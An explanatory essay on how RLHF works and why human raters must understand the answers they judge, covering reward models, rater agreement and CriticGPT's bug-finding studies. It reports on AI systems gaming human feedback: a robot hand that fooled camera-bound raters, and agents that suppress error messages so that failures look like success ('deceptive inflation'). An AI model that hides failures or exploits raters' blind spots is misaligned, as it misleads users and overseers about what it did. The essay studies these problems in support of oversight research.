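# Human feedback as a bottleneck: why rating a model's answers requires understanding them

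## How does a person's rating train a model?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model continues whatever text it receives, which is not the same as answering a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

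Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods behind that difference. People compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model on those comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method depends on people being able to recognise a good answer when they see it, but they don't have to write down what makes it good.

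### From a pick to a score

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model in training, called the policy, produces two answers. Answer A sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the length is even. Answer B sorts the list and always returns a single item from the middle. B is shorter and easier to read, but it fails on most lists of even length. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. A rater (a person paid to compare or score model answers) reads both and picks A.

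That pick is one comparison, and the method needs many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To get more comparisons from each prompt, the researchers asked raters to rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a set of 33,000 prompts yielded roughly ten times as many comparisons or more.

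The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. They take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that puts out a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the picks:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where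 the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of the game. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also predict 73%, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes correct.

For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater picked. They then adjust the reward model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to reduce the average loss. With the scores above, a pick of A gives a loss of 0.31, while a pick of B would have given 1.31. Picks of the lower-scored answer therefore change the parameters most.

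The score comes from a network that takes in the whole text, so raising A's score also raises the scores of similar answers, including answers nobody has read. The rater picked A because it handles even-length lists, but A is also longer than B, and the reward model can't determine from a single comparison which property led to the pick. OpenAI researchers measured a similar confusion in an earlier project on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

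### From a score to a new policy

The raters' work is now over for the round. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Each score covers a whole answer, so it doesn't indicate which line of a function earned it.

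The algorithm does not maximise the score alone. For each answer it uses

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, the model before this stage of training. The ratio of the two measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model on that answer. The developers choose β, a small positive number that sets how strongly R penalizes this movement. Training aims to maximize the average of R over prompts and answers.

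Suppose the median function scores 1.2 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty is 0.15 and the net reward is 1.05. Real runs drift much further. The average logarithm reached 18 in the smaller of Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies, which at the same β reduces the average score by 0.9.

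Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters a lot because a reward model only roughly approximates its raters' preferences, and is reliable only for answers similar to those they compared. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies under progressively weaker penalties, against an earlier version of their reward model, and had raters judge the results. The summaries improved with light training. With more training, the raters' opinion fell while the predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences.

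Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. One shortcut, a 2023 method called direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods get their information from the raters' choices.

### What the raters see

Ouyang and colleagues include screenshots of their rating interface. One page shows the instruction on the left and a single answer on the right, with a scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality and yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or gives harmful advice. After scoring the answers one at a time, the rater drags them into ranked columns, with ties allowed. The paper lists twelve rating fields, including one for made-up information but none for whether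 code runs. Programming prompts were very rare in the training data, which makes this omission less surprising. Close to half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and another ninth asked for brainstorming.

The written instructions define three qualities. A helpful answer follows the user's intention in clear language and does not ramble, a truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead, and a harmless one causes no injury to people, property or institutions. These qualities can conflict, so the raters also needed an order of priority, which changed during the project. When they compared answers to produce InstructGPT's training data, their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user above the other two, but for the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

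Raters in the summarisation project did more work on each item. They first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed the qualities to weigh in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with style.

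Christiano and colleagues report that raters took three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each lasting one or two seconds. Stiennon and colleagues report only that their training set took thousands of hours of rater time. The set they released holds about 65,000 comparisons, so if "thousands" means two to five thousand, each comparison took around two to five minutes, including any training time the total covers. The best evidence for InstructGPT is a screenshot in which a clock shows 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third of eleven pages, though this is one moment in one task, not an average. A few minutes is a reasonable guess for text of this length, which is enough time to read a short answer closely but not much time to test it.

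### How often raters agree

The raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. OpenAI had picked these raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. This screening does not seem to explain their agreement, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group who took no screening test and contributed nothing to training, and those raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

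Stiennon and colleagues found similar agreement for summaries. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset of comparisons. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparison with each other. This suggests that a fair part of the disagreement came from one reader noticing things another had missed, though people may also give way to each other in discussion.

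These figures also indicate how well a reward model can do. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of raters left out of training 69.6% of the time. This is about as well as one rater's choice predicts another's.

Agreement between raters does not measure correctness. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability p, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.726 gives p = 0.84 or p = 0.16. The raters could therefore be right about five times in six or only about one time in six, and only an outside check on the answers could show which.

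It is also optimistic to assume that raters make mistakes independently. In the example of the two median functions, raters who skim the code and never think about lists of even length may all prefer B, which is shorter and reads better. They would then agree 100% of the time, and all of them would have approved the wrong answer. Adding raters does not correct a mistake that most of them share, though it can help with individual slips. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters instead of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which is consistent with voting cancelling such slips.

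The standard way to handle rater error is to assume that some ratings are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer over another never goes above 95%. This accounts for a tired rater who presses the wrong key. But when many raters err in the same direction, the reward model is fitted to their error as it would be to any other preference.

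The distinction matters more for some prompts than for others. A function that computes a median is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For a bedtime story or a list of ideas, correctness may depend on little beyond what readers like, in which case consistent raters are most of what a developer could want.

### Where the method came from, and what ratings do now

Researchers had trained software agents on human scores before 2017; Lambert points to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions one after another. But a learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, got around this with the reward model, which scored the agent in the person's place most of the time. Their raters had no special expertise and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions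 with Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise on a screen.

OpenAI then applied the method to text. In a first attempt, the raters' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers', and the model learned the raters' version. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and constant checks of agreement. They also used only posts from sections of Reddit that the general public could understand. On those posts, a model trained on ratings beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated such summaries did so in 43%. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to the usual range of requests from OpenAI's customers, and found that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter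 InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI said that it trained the first ChatGPT, later in 2022, with the same methods and slightly different data collection.

By 2026, ratings had a narrower role in training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for correcting the harmful or otherwise undesirable text that a pretrained model tends to reproduce. Lambert, writing in September, describes it as one component among several. Developers first train the model on example answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer kind of reinforcement learning, which takes its reward from automatic checks such as test suites, improves performance in fields like mathematics and programming. The two accounts are compatible because RLHF can be the main way to correct undesirable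 text while being only one part of training.

Recent technical reports support Lambert's account, and they also show how few new ratings some developers now commission. *GLM-5* (2026), on the model of that name, describes a reward that combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. The human work it stresses is writing. Experts supply answers as examples of good style, because training on model-written text alone tends to drift towards verbose and formulaic prose. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, includes a stage called RLHF for which nobody rated anything new. Its developers downloaded an existing open reward model, and the training run used the prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but not the preferences themselves.

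People also check the automatic judges at the end of the process. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models compared a newly trained policy with its starting point, and their majority verdict favoured the new policy in 63.3% of cases and the old one in 13.3%. Human raters who did not know which answer came from which policy favoured the new one in 50.7% of cases and the old one in 8.7%. They also preferred the new policy overall, then, but called far more ties. The test was small and the raters were not experts, so the paper treats the result only as a diagnostic check.

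## Why must the rater understand the answer?

In RLHF, information about correctness can only enter through the raters' choices. The reward model learns what raters approve of, and their approval depends on correctness only when they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Otherwise, it depends on features they can see, such as a confident tone, length or polish, and training then produces more of those features.

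*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. The reward model is itself trained on human ratings, so a mistake that raters share enters it in training and goes undetected in the test.

The two median functions also illustrate the second step. A rater can pick the correct function without being able to write either, but has to know how the median of an even-length list works and think to test the functions on such a list. A rater who doesn't know this sees two short functions that both run and return plausible numbers, and has to choose on some other basis.

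A rater who doesn't understand an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. Casper and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can raise their ratings. They also mention that raters who have to pick text meeting certain constraints may favour evasive answers with little substance. Length and polish are plausible cues too, because anyone can see them, but how strongly they sway raters has to be measured. Relying on cues can be reasonable. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, a rater who can't check an answer does better by picking the confident one than by choosing at random.

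Judging answers by a cue such as a confident tone stops working once training rewards the cue itself. A model can sound confident in any answer, but being right more often is difficult, so tone becomes a less reliable sign of correctness. Further rounds of rating may not fix this. According to Casper and colleagues, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the answers people see next, and features it underrates disappear. Raters then can't choose answers with the underrated features, because the model no longer produces them.

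### Random errors and shared errors

How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the better of two answers, and slips of attention then reverse 30% of the picks at random. The better answer still wins 66% of comparisons:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, but the better answer still scores higher, as it would at any random error rate below one half.

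Now let A be correct but plain, and B wrong but polished. A rater who notices the error in B picks A. A rater who misses it prefers B 80% of the time. If raters notice the error 30% of the time, A wins only 44% of comparisons:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

More labels help when raters' errors are random but hurt when a polished wrong answer misleads them. With random errors, the majority of 101 independent comparisons favours the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. With the polished wrong answer, the majority favours the better answer about 11% of the time, and with 1,001 comparisons it does so less than 0.01% of the time. If raters are misled this way, a developer who buys more labels because the data seem doubtful would become more certain of the wrong ranking.

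Raters don't have to be very reliable to avoid this. If they notice the error with probability d, A wins d + 0.2 × (1 − d) of comparisons, which reaches one half at d = 0.375. This break-even rate rises with the appeal of B's polish. If raters who miss the error prefer B only 60% of the time, noticing it 17% of the time is enough. If they always prefer B, they need to notice it half the time. So raters need to catch errors often enough to outweigh whatever else influences them, but they don't need to understand every answer fully.

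Training the policy can turn a small lead among raters into a much larger one in the model's answers. If A gets 44% of the picks, the reward model scores B about 0.24 higher. The policy is trained to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At a β of 0.05, a gap of 0.24 makes B about 124 times as likely relative to A as it was before training. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how raters split 56 to 44 can produce a model that almost always gives the wrong answer.

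Raters can also overlook good answers. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of action that always looks worth 1, and another that raters recognise as worth 10 in 40% of cases and think worthless in the rest. Raters prefer the first type in 60% of comparisons, although even the perceived value of the second averages 4. A comparison records which option the rater preferred but not by how much, so a strong preference for the second type counts no more than a slight preference for the first.

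### Is judging easier than producing?

The main reply is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so people can supervise work they could not do themselves. Jan Leike, who co-wrote Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while at OpenAI. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. People can also tell who is winning a game they play badly, or compare phones they could not build.

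Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet when the conference sent papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time for the most highly rated papers. The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement between committees, like agreement between raters, also doesn't show that either is right.

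Leike himself lists exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than producing it. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them, and low-quality products often flood that market. We would expect something similar with model answers if raters can't judge what they don't understand. Leike also warns that answers built to mislead may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. If a developer distrusts a model's code too much to run it, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

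Even where the reply holds, it only compares two amounts of effort, whereas RLHF needs a particular rater to judge a particular answer correctly in the time available. Twelve hours of expert review is a small fraction of 1,000 hours, but it is far more than the few minutes a rater probably spends on a comparison. Leike's version of the claim is also about assisted humans having an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems, so it is less reassuring when the policy knows much more than the rater.

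A rater can judge an answer by following its reasoning, checking the result against what the prompt asked for, or observing what happens when someone acts on the answer. These differences help explain why examples support different conclusions.

A rater can judge a sudoku solution without knowing how the model found it. The rater checks the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeated digits, and confirms that the printed digits are unchanged. Someone who could never solve the puzzle can do this in a couple of minutes.

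If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a rater who runs it on 20 random inputs has a 0.2% chance of seeing it fail, and would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance. Reading the code might reveal the bug sooner, but the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. A million runs in actual use would produce about a hundred failures, but by then the rater would already have approved the program. Wei notes that good test cases, written in advance, make checking quick, but whoever writes them has to think of the rare input.

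Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. That is true of what appears on the screen, but a layperson can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

A rater learns little about a long proof by checking its result separately. Trying examples can show that a theorem is false but usually can't show that it is true, and a true theorem can have an invalid proof. No real-world outcome would reveal the mistake either. Unless the proof is in a form that a computer can check, the rater has to follow the reasoning, and one bad step makes the proof invalid. A rater who judges each step correctly 99% of the time, independently, has only a 13% chance of judging all the steps in a 200-step proof correctly.

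Strategic advice is even harder to check. Suppose a company asks whether to enter a new market. The rater has no result to check when reading the answer, because the outcome takes years. Even then, it depends partly on luck and doesn't show what would have happened if the company had stayed out. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test on a general population. The rater can follow the reasoning in the advice, but a coherent argument from a false claim about the market reads as well as one from a true claim, and only someone who knows the market can tell them apart.

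The reply therefore works well for answers like the sudoku, which raters can check directly. For the rare bug, the proof and the advice, the rater needs much of the knowledge that a competent author would have, or a test written by someone who has that knowledge.

Raters can reject answers they don't understand, but only if they notice that they don't understand them. For example, someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one that stops only if an unsolved conjecture is false, can reject it and ask for another. Consistent rejections would push the policy towards answers that people can check. But a polished wrong answer gives raters little reason to suspect that they haven't understood it. Whoever writes an answer also has an advantage, because they can keep to methods they know well, while the rater has to deal with whatever methods the writer chose.

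### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Sometimes a capable rater lacks the information to judge well. Casper and colleagues describe a project in which people rated a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, where it appeared to be in the right place.

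Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. They assume that the rater has fixed values and would rate correctly, apart from random noise, if everything were visible. But the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what might have produced it and values it at the average over those possibilities:

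G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Let s be the sequence of events that took place and O(s) be what the rater sees of it. After seeing O(s), the rater gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). If G(s′) is the true value of s′, the rater's estimate of the value of s is G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over every possible s′. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs, up to a constant, instead of the G that the developers wanted. The policy then learns to produce events that look good to the rater.

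In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install CUDA, software for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. Using values invented for illustration, say a success is worth 10, skipping is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. If half of attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 4 on average and an attempt that hides errors is worth 2.5.

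After a hidden failure the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had skipped the installation. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure values it at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, more than the 4 of a normal attempt, so training reinforces it. If the rater puts the chance above 40%, hiding errors looks worse than a normal attempt. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, though their definition doesn't require any intention to mislead. It means that the trained policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and that the rater overestimates the trained policy by more on average.

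Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the values stay the same but attempts succeed only 10% of the time, a normal attempt is worth −0.8, so the agent should skip the installation. But a rater who thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 90% of the time values a silent log at −4.5. Training then favours a pointless attempt, because a visible error shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. In their own example, a program prints a long log that nobody wants, because a sceptical rater would mistake a silent success for a skipped task.

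They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the truly best policy doesn't look best and the best-looking policy isn't truly best. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can increase only if the overestimate grows or the underestimate shrinks.

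If answers are either right or wrong and raters are sure of their verdicts, the average overestimate is the share of answers that are wrong but that raters approve (false positives). Researchers have since measured how training changes this share.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method fits the same choices. Lang and colleagues regard their model of the rater as optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. They identify one exception, which is that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved could rate it correctly without seeing anything it did.

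Strictly, the result is about missing information, and a rater can see every line of a program without understanding it. But the two situations are similar because in both, what the rater has taken in fits several possibilities, some good and some bad, and the rating depends on which ones the rater thinks are likely. Casper and colleagues make the related point that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability.

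### What a model of the rater's beliefs could recover

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what developers could learn if they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. They write those beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible sequence of events. If G lists the value of each sequence, developers could infer B · G from unlimited feedback, up to a constant. But if changing the values by G′ leaves this product the same, so that B · G′ = 0, then G and G + G′ predict the same choices and no amount of feedback can distinguish them. They call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only changes that could come from adding up rewards for individual states.

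In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater sees this log and considers both cases equally likely. The rater would then make the same choices whether they valued both cases at 10, or valued a normal success at 0 and one with suppressed errors at 20, because the average is 10 either way. A developer who inferred the values of 0 and 20 would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

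In the example with the unwanted log, the ambiguity is zero, so the feedback does determine the true values. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater, in four settings where standard RLHF failed to find the best policy. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. When it isn't zero, some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

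In practice, nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more general theory of what raters believe about an AI system's behaviour, and includes a case in which the rater fails to detect a vulnerability in code. A simple version of this case shows how feedback could still help. Suppose a rater values working code at 5 and a vulnerability at −20. The rater misses the vulnerability in a long program and rates it 5, but spots the same kind of vulnerability in a short program and rates that program −15. A system that knows what the rater believed each time can work out from the two ratings that the rater values a vulnerability at −20. If it also knows that the long program contains one, it can correct that program's score from 5 to −15.

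If the rater never recognises a vulnerability in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so developers can't make the correction. More generally, developers can recover the true values only if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree about everything the AI system might actually do. The paper suggests using foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to represent raters' beliefs, so that developers don't have to specify them by hand, but it doesn't test this. Such a system would still depend on understanding, because some part of it has to detect that the long program has a vulnerability and that the rater missed it.

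### Which limits are fundamental?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems they survey into tractable ones, which better practice could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome.

| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Selecting and instructing raters; raters' harmful biases; deliberate sabotage by raters; careless mistakes; partial observability; biased data collection | Judging difficult tasks; raters whom a model can mislead; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback |
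| Reward model | Evaluating the reward model | Expressing one person's values as a reward; representing a diverse society with one reward; wrong generalisation from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Making training effective; vulnerability to attack; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in answers | Poor performance in new situations despite correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |
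| Training the reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data; the balance between efficiency and overfitting | None |

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" separates tractable problems from fundamental ones, though it calls the distinction soft and several cases marginal. Careless mistakes count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce them, but not eliminate them. The difficulty of judging hard answers counts as fundamental because human ability is limited however good the conditions are. The paper cites, among other evidence, a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

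Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that what the rater sees is fixed. Casper and colleagues propose to change it by giving raters all the information the policy has, so they can class partial observability as tractable without contradicting the theorem. They concede that this information may be hard to present in a form people can easily understand. A full record of an agent's work could run to thousands of lines, and a rater who receives all of it no longer lacks information but has a difficult task. The full record may help a systems administrator, but it doesn't help a rater who can't read the log.

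## How well do programmers judge code written by a model?

Programming should be one of the easier fields in which to rate model answers, because a rater can run a program and see what it does. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers asked raters from the pool used for ChatGPT's training to review short pieces of Python code, most of it written by ChatGPT. They compared these reviews with the output of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained as a critic (a model that points out flaws in another model's answer). The figures describe the raters and models of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but the study is still useful because the researchers knew where many of the bugs were.

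The raters worked under good conditions. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, whereas raters in OpenAI's earlier projects probably spent a few minutes on a comparison. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, which they did only 4% of the time. The answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or parts of words), or perhaps 30 to 40 lines of code.

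### Planting bugs

Researchers can't count the bugs a reviewer misses unless they know the bugs exist. For ordinary model answers, their only evidence is often another person's review. McAleese and colleagues solved this with tampering, in which a rater inserts a subtle bug into an answer written by ChatGPT and describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. For example, a rater could edit the correct median function from earlier so that it averages the wrong two items when the list has an even length. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it would then return 3.5 instead of 2.5. If a second person reviews the function and doesn't mention the bug, the researchers can count a miss.

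The raters who planted bugs also had a critic model, and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler, and the research team also found them harder to spot. If anything, the requirement should have favoured the human reviewers in the later comparison, because raters had selected the bugs partly for getting past a model.

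Tampering also supplied most of the training data for CriticGPT. After planting a bug, the rater compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one consisting of the rater's own notes. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. The researchers trained the critic with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to the overall rankings.

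CriticGPT learned from human ratings, but mostly from raters who already knew what was wrong with the code. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect the ratings were the cause. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when nobody had told them about a specific bug, and agreed more when they had a description of one.

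The last step was a search over possible critiques. The critic quotes a passage of code and comments on it, then does the same for another passage. At each stage the system keeps the most promising drafts and extends them, producing 28 candidates in all. It picks the one with the highest value of

r + λ · h

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a weight that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The main version of CriticGPT commented on four passages on average.

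### What the raters missed

When people from the pool reviewed code with planted bugs, they caught substantially fewer bugs than CriticGPT did, and also fewer than ordinary ChatGPT did when prompted to review the code. Raters who compared the critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also tested bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and that a rater had already pointed out during normal training. On these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These preferences are weaker evidence than the counts of planted bugs caught, because a preference can depend on style as well as on what a critique finds.

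The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones, but they weren't mistakes a model would make by itself. The natural bugs had all been caught by a person before. Neither set could include a natural bug that every rater had missed, so these tests can't show how often raters overlook the errors that models actually make.

The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's real training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers.

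The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, not of all of them. If the critic had flagged half, the finding would imply serious problems in at least 12% of all "flawless" answers. The reviewers could also have been wrong about some answers, because they had just read a critique that might have persuaded them. Even so, the researchers report that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had collected to train its models. The first rater had approved each of these answers, so the training signal had rewarded the mistakes.

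### Why they missed it

After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the gap between people and models. The most important was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The second was that they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. The third was that some of the planted bugs were hard to spot. The researchers ranked these reasons by judgement and did not measure how much each contributed.

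Lack of time was probably not a factor, since people spent 50 minutes on a few dozen lines of code. Short reviews seem to have more to do with thoroughness than with time. They also make the comparison a little unfair, because a reviewer who makes more claims is more likely to mention the bug, even if some of the claims are wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows both the knowledge a reviewer needs and the drawback of commenting on everything. The prompt required a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's function converted the file's location to a full path and checked that it started with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique identified a flaw in this check, which someone could get around by giving another directory a similar name, such as /safedir_old. A rater who tried one file inside /safedir and one in an unrelated directory would see correct results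 both times, and would need to know about this weakness to think of testing for it. But the critique also listed opening files only for reading as a problem that could create vulnerabilities, although the prompt didn't require anything more.

The researchers add that some people could surely outperform the models of the time. They tested a representative sample of the experienced raters OpenAI used in production, not the best reviewers available. This is the right group to test for RLHF, because these raters' choices became the training data, but the results don't show what an expert in the relevant library would have caught.

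### Did the critics lead to better verdicts?

McAleese and colleagues also had people review code with CriticGPT's help. Reviewers started from the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add new ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they contributed mainly by removing some of the critic's false alarms and rarely by finding bugs it had missed. Their reviews were more complete than reviews people wrote alone, and about as complete as the critic's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the critic's reviews, but more than unassisted human ones. On natural errors, raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60% of the time.

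For RLHF, the rater also has to pick the right answer, and a better list of flaws doesn't guarantee this. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe a direct test with programming-competition problems. Each rater saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's test suite and was treated as correct, and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running any code. Some raters also saw CriticGPT-style critiques of both solutions. The raters became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critiques did not help significantly.

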